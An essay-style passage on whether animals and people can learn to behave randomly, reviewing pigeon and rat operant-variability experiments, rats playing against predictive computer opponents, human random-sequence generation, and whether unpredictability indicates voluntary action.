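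Success on this task doesn't prove that a bird is choosing at random. A bird that cycled through six learned sequences would meet the requirement every time, whereas one that pecked at random would meet it on 98 per cent of trials. When the sequence had to differ from the previous 50, a bird would have had to cycle through at least 51 sequences to succeed every time, while random pecking would still have succeeded on 82 per cent of trials. Neuringer and Jensen (2010) report in *Operant Variability and Voluntary Action* that the birds' variability approached that of a random model under this stricter requirement.

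They also describe experiments in which rewards controlled the level of variability quite finely. Grunow and Neuringer gave rats two levers and a key, which allow 27 sequences of three responses. Rats in one group earned food only for sequences that made up no more than 3.7 per cent of their recent ones, the share each sequence would have if the rats responded at random. Three other groups had progressively easier requirements and varied their behaviour correspondingly less. In another experiment, Page and Neuringer's pigeons learned to repeat one sequence when the keys were blue and to vary their sequences when the keys were red. When the experimenters swapped the colours, the birds learned to do the opposite.

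People can vary one aspect of what they do while holding another constant. Ross and Neuringer had students draw rectangles on a screen for points, without telling them what earned a point. One group had to keep the size roughly the same while varying the shape and position, another had to keep the position, and a third had to keep the shape. All three groups learned to do what earned them points.

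Neuringer and Jensen base a theory of voluntary action on this research. In their view, a voluntary act is aimed at a rewarding result, and its consequences affect both its form and how predictable it is. A driver nearly always brakes at a red light, but could become less predictable if that were an advantage. The theory explains why voluntary behaviour can be either habitual or erratic, and why neither a reflex nor a throw of dice seems voluntary. But it identifies voluntary behaviour by how the behaviour changes over many occasions, so it doesn't show whether a pigeon meant its third peck to land on the left key.

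### Whether the pigeons learned to vary

Nergaard and Holth (2020), in *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension*, accept that these schedules make behaviour more varied but doubt that the animals learn to vary. Once a sequence has earned food, repeating it earns nothing for a while. Animals are known to vary their behaviour when a response is no longer rewarded, a condition psychologists call extinction. One of the new responses then earns food, and the animal repeats it until it too stops earning food. On this account, the variety is a by-product of the schedule strengthening and weakening many particular responses.

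Page and Neuringer's control condition was supposed to rule out explanations of this sort, since the birds went without food equally often in both conditions. Nergaard and Holth reply that a bird in the control condition could peck the same sequence all day and still get food now and then. No response stopped producing food for long, so the control didn't reproduce the extinction of repeated responses that occurs when food depends on variety.

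We can use Müller and Briegel's model to support this reply. Suppose the trained cat that forgets nothing, with its strengths of 11 for jumping and 1 for walking away, now gets a reward of 1 only when it does something different from last time. If it jumps with probability *p*, it jumps after walking away on a fraction of about *p*(1 − *p*) of occasions, and walks away after jumping equally often. Both connections therefore gain strength at the same average rate. When each has gained 100, their strengths are 111 and 101, and the cat jumps only 52 per cent of the time. If it were rewarded equally often whatever it did, it would on average keep its preference for jumping, as it did when the floor was also warm.

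So, like the pigeons, this cat becomes more random when variety is rewarded but not when rewards are independent of what it does. Yet it has no mechanism for regulating randomness, and learns only about jumping and about walking away.

Nergaard and Holth also point out several ways in which variability differs from other learned behaviour. Delaying a reward usually weakens learning, but it has little effect on variability. Alcohol disrupts learned repetition more than learned variation. Forced pauses between pecks, which should make a sequence harder to learn, make pigeons vary more. In one of Morris's experiments, pigeons had to produce four-peck sequences that each differed from the previous two sequences. Without pauses, fewer than 32 per cent of their sequences met this requirement, compared with about 75 per cent with a two-second pause after each peck. Random pecking would have met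 it 88 per cent of the time.

Neuringer suggests an explanation for some of these findings: the variation comes from a random process inside the animal. Remembering earlier pecks would then only interfere, so pauses and alcohol should do little harm. Extinction can't fully explain the variation when birds earn food on every trial, as they did in one of Page and Neuringer's sessions, because no trial goes unrewarded. Nergaard and Holth answer that the extinction may have happened earlier in training, and that birds sometimes settle into a fixed cycle when the requirement is easy.

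*The modulation of operant variation* (Stahlman and Blaisdell, 2011) cites studies in which animals varied their behaviour more when they expected less reward. But when Grunow and Neuringer made food rarer, the rats that had been required to vary most became less varied and those required to vary least became more varied, so lower expectations alone can't explain both changes.

A record of each response could help to decide the matter. If a random process produces the variation, an animal should be no more likely to repeat a response that has just earned food than one that hasn't. If Nergaard and Holth are right, it should repeat rewarded responses and drop them when they no longer earn food. Neuringer himself found some of this pattern in one analysis: rats tended to begin a new sequence on the lever where the last one had ended if that sequence had earned food, and on the other lever if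 it had not. Nergaard and Holth recommend experiments with clearly different kinds of response and no forced pauses, because it is hard to tell what an animal is repeating when each response is a string of pecks on two keys.

On either account, past rewards determined how varied the animals' behaviour was, so a level of randomness can be learned. The disagreement matters more for intention. If a pigeon learns to vary, variety may be something it aims at, but if it only learns and unlearns particular sequences, variety is not its aim, just as the 52 per cent is not the cat's.

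### Prey, predators and a computer opponent

Varied behaviour is especially useful to an animal when another animal is trying to predict what it will do. Brembs describes a water snake that exploits the escape reflex of fish. A fish that senses a sudden change of pressure on one side bends and darts the other way, so the snake startles it with one part of its body and waits with its mouth where the fish will go. A cockroach that senses a puff of air also runs away from it, but its angle varies so much that a predator can't anticipate its path. Evolution may have favoured this variation without giving the cockroach any way to adjust it, in which case the escape resembles the tadpole's random bend.

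*Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues, 2014) tested whether rats can switch to random choice when they need to. A rat chose between a left and a right port while a computer searched the rat's past choices for patterns and predicted the next one. The rat got a reward only if the prediction was wrong. Choosing at random would earn a reward on half the trials, whatever method the computer used.

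The weakest of three computer opponents ignored small biases. Some rats eventually beat it on as many as 60 per cent of trials, which they could do only by exploiting the way it made its predictions. The strongest opponent used a machine-learning method that combined many weak clues. Against it, the rats made less patterned choices and won about 48 per cent of the time.

Tervo and colleagues then changed the task without any signal, to test whether the rats had stopped using their experience. The sequence left-left-right now always earned a reward, and a rat that did nothing else would earn one on a third of its choices. Rats that had played the middle opponent discovered this, and by the third session they earned rewards on about 24 per cent of choices. Rats that had played the strongest opponent reached only 14.5 per cent, no better than random choice. They had produced the winning sequence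 by chance about as often as the others in the first session, so they had the opportunity to learn it, but they seem to have ignored the results of their choices.

The switch depended on the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps animals use what they have learned about their situation. When Tervo and colleagues temporarily silenced this region, rats that knew the hidden sequence largely stopped producing it. Silencing the region made no difference to rats playing the strongest opponent, which suggests that these rats were no longer relying on it.

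A small group of cells deeper in the brain, the locus coeruleus, releases noradrenaline into this region. Boosting this input prevented five rats that had played the middle opponent from learning the hidden sequence. Suppressing it restored learning in five rats that had played the strongest opponent, and they reached about 22 per cent by the third session. Similarly, *Dual contributions of noradrenaline to behavioural flexibility and motivation* reports that reducing the activity of the locus coeruleus with a drug made three monkeys' choices more consistent.

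Tervo and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment can prove the rats' choices were truly random. The rats' 48 per cent reward rate was reliably below the 50 per cent expected from unbiased random choice, so either they had a slight bias or their brains were using an imperfect substitute for chance. They also regulated their randomness rather crudely, as they kept choosing at random for at least three sessions after a simple pattern had begun to bring more rewards.

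People also resort to randomness after losing. *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure* found this in players of a competitive game, and those who did it most were the least successful. Random choice may still be a safe default against an opponent who can predict everything else a player tries.

Experience of a strong opponent led the rats to choose at random, so their history helps to explain why they chose in that way. Once they were doing so, the results of earlier choices had little effect on whether a rat went left or right. But the rat was still going to a port to get a reward, just as a person who tosses a coin and follows it is still carrying out a plan. Going to a port can therefore have an aim even when going to the left one in particular doesn't. This makes it hard to accept that a choice belongs to the rat only if learning has favoured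 that very choice, since these choices would then not be the rat's.

### People who try to be random

In *Heterogeneous Suppression of Sequential Effects in Random Sequence Generation, but Not in Operant Learning*, Shteingart and Loewenstein (2016) analysed the choices of 30 students who had each written down 1,000 imaginary coin tosses, meant to pass for real ones. A model that used only a student's last few choices predicted the next one correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

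The students kept heads and tails too evenly balanced within short stretches. The previous toss also clearly affected 20 of the 30 students, but some tended to repeat it and others to switch, so the effect almost disappeared in the average. A single model for everyone therefore predicted only about 54 per cent of choices.

Shteingart and Loewenstein compared the students with 200 people in another experiment, who had repeatedly chosen between two unmarked buttons that paid out different amounts of money. After allowing for the effect of the payments, they found that these people's recent choices influenced the next one much more strongly than the students' did, and in much the same way from person to person. They conclude that people who try to be random suppress the usual influence of their recent choices, each in a different way. The comparison supports this conclusion, but it involves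 different people doing different tasks, so it doesn't directly show that anyone suppressed that influence. If the conclusion is right, people can deliberately reduce the effect of their habits but can't remove it.

Practice may help people behave randomly. Neuringer found that people could learn to satisfy a series of statistical tests of randomness if they saw graphs of their results after every 100 responses. Nergaard and Holth object that the experimenter also explained the tests and suggested how to meet them, so the participants may have been following instructions. This weakens the claim that reward alone taught them to vary, but it makes the experiment better evidence about intention, because these people, unlike the pigeons, knew they were trying to be unpredictable.

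### Unpredictability as a sign of voluntary action

Psychologists often use unpredictability to pick out voluntary acts. *The psychology of volition* (Frith, 2013) explains that an observer who can't ask an animal or a person about their experience has to go by behaviour, and that the situation doesn't fully determine a voluntary act, as it does a reflex. In one condition of a typical experiment, participants press the left key when a red light comes on, and in the other they press whichever key they like. Choosing freely activates some of the same brain areas as trying to produce a random sequence. Frith suggests that such experiments, including Libet's, in effect ask people to be unpredictable.

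But Frith accepts that participants act voluntarily in both conditions, since they could ignore the instructions. Someone who presses left because the light is red acts intentionally but entirely predictably, so unpredictability isn't necessary for intentional action. It isn't sufficient either, or the tadpole's bend would be a voluntary act. Unpredictability helps distinguish free choices from instructed ones in the laboratory, but it is a poor guide to whether an act is intentional.

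A record of someone's key presses also cannot show whether they intended each particular press. Suppose a participant presses left on half of the trials, in no detectable order. She may have decided on left each time, or she may have intended only to press one of the keys and let her hand go to either. One way to tell would be to jam the left key on one trial just as she reaches for it. If she pushes harder or tries again, she was probably aiming at the left key, but if she just presses the right one, she probably only meant to press a key. A similar test might work with a rat on its way to the left port.
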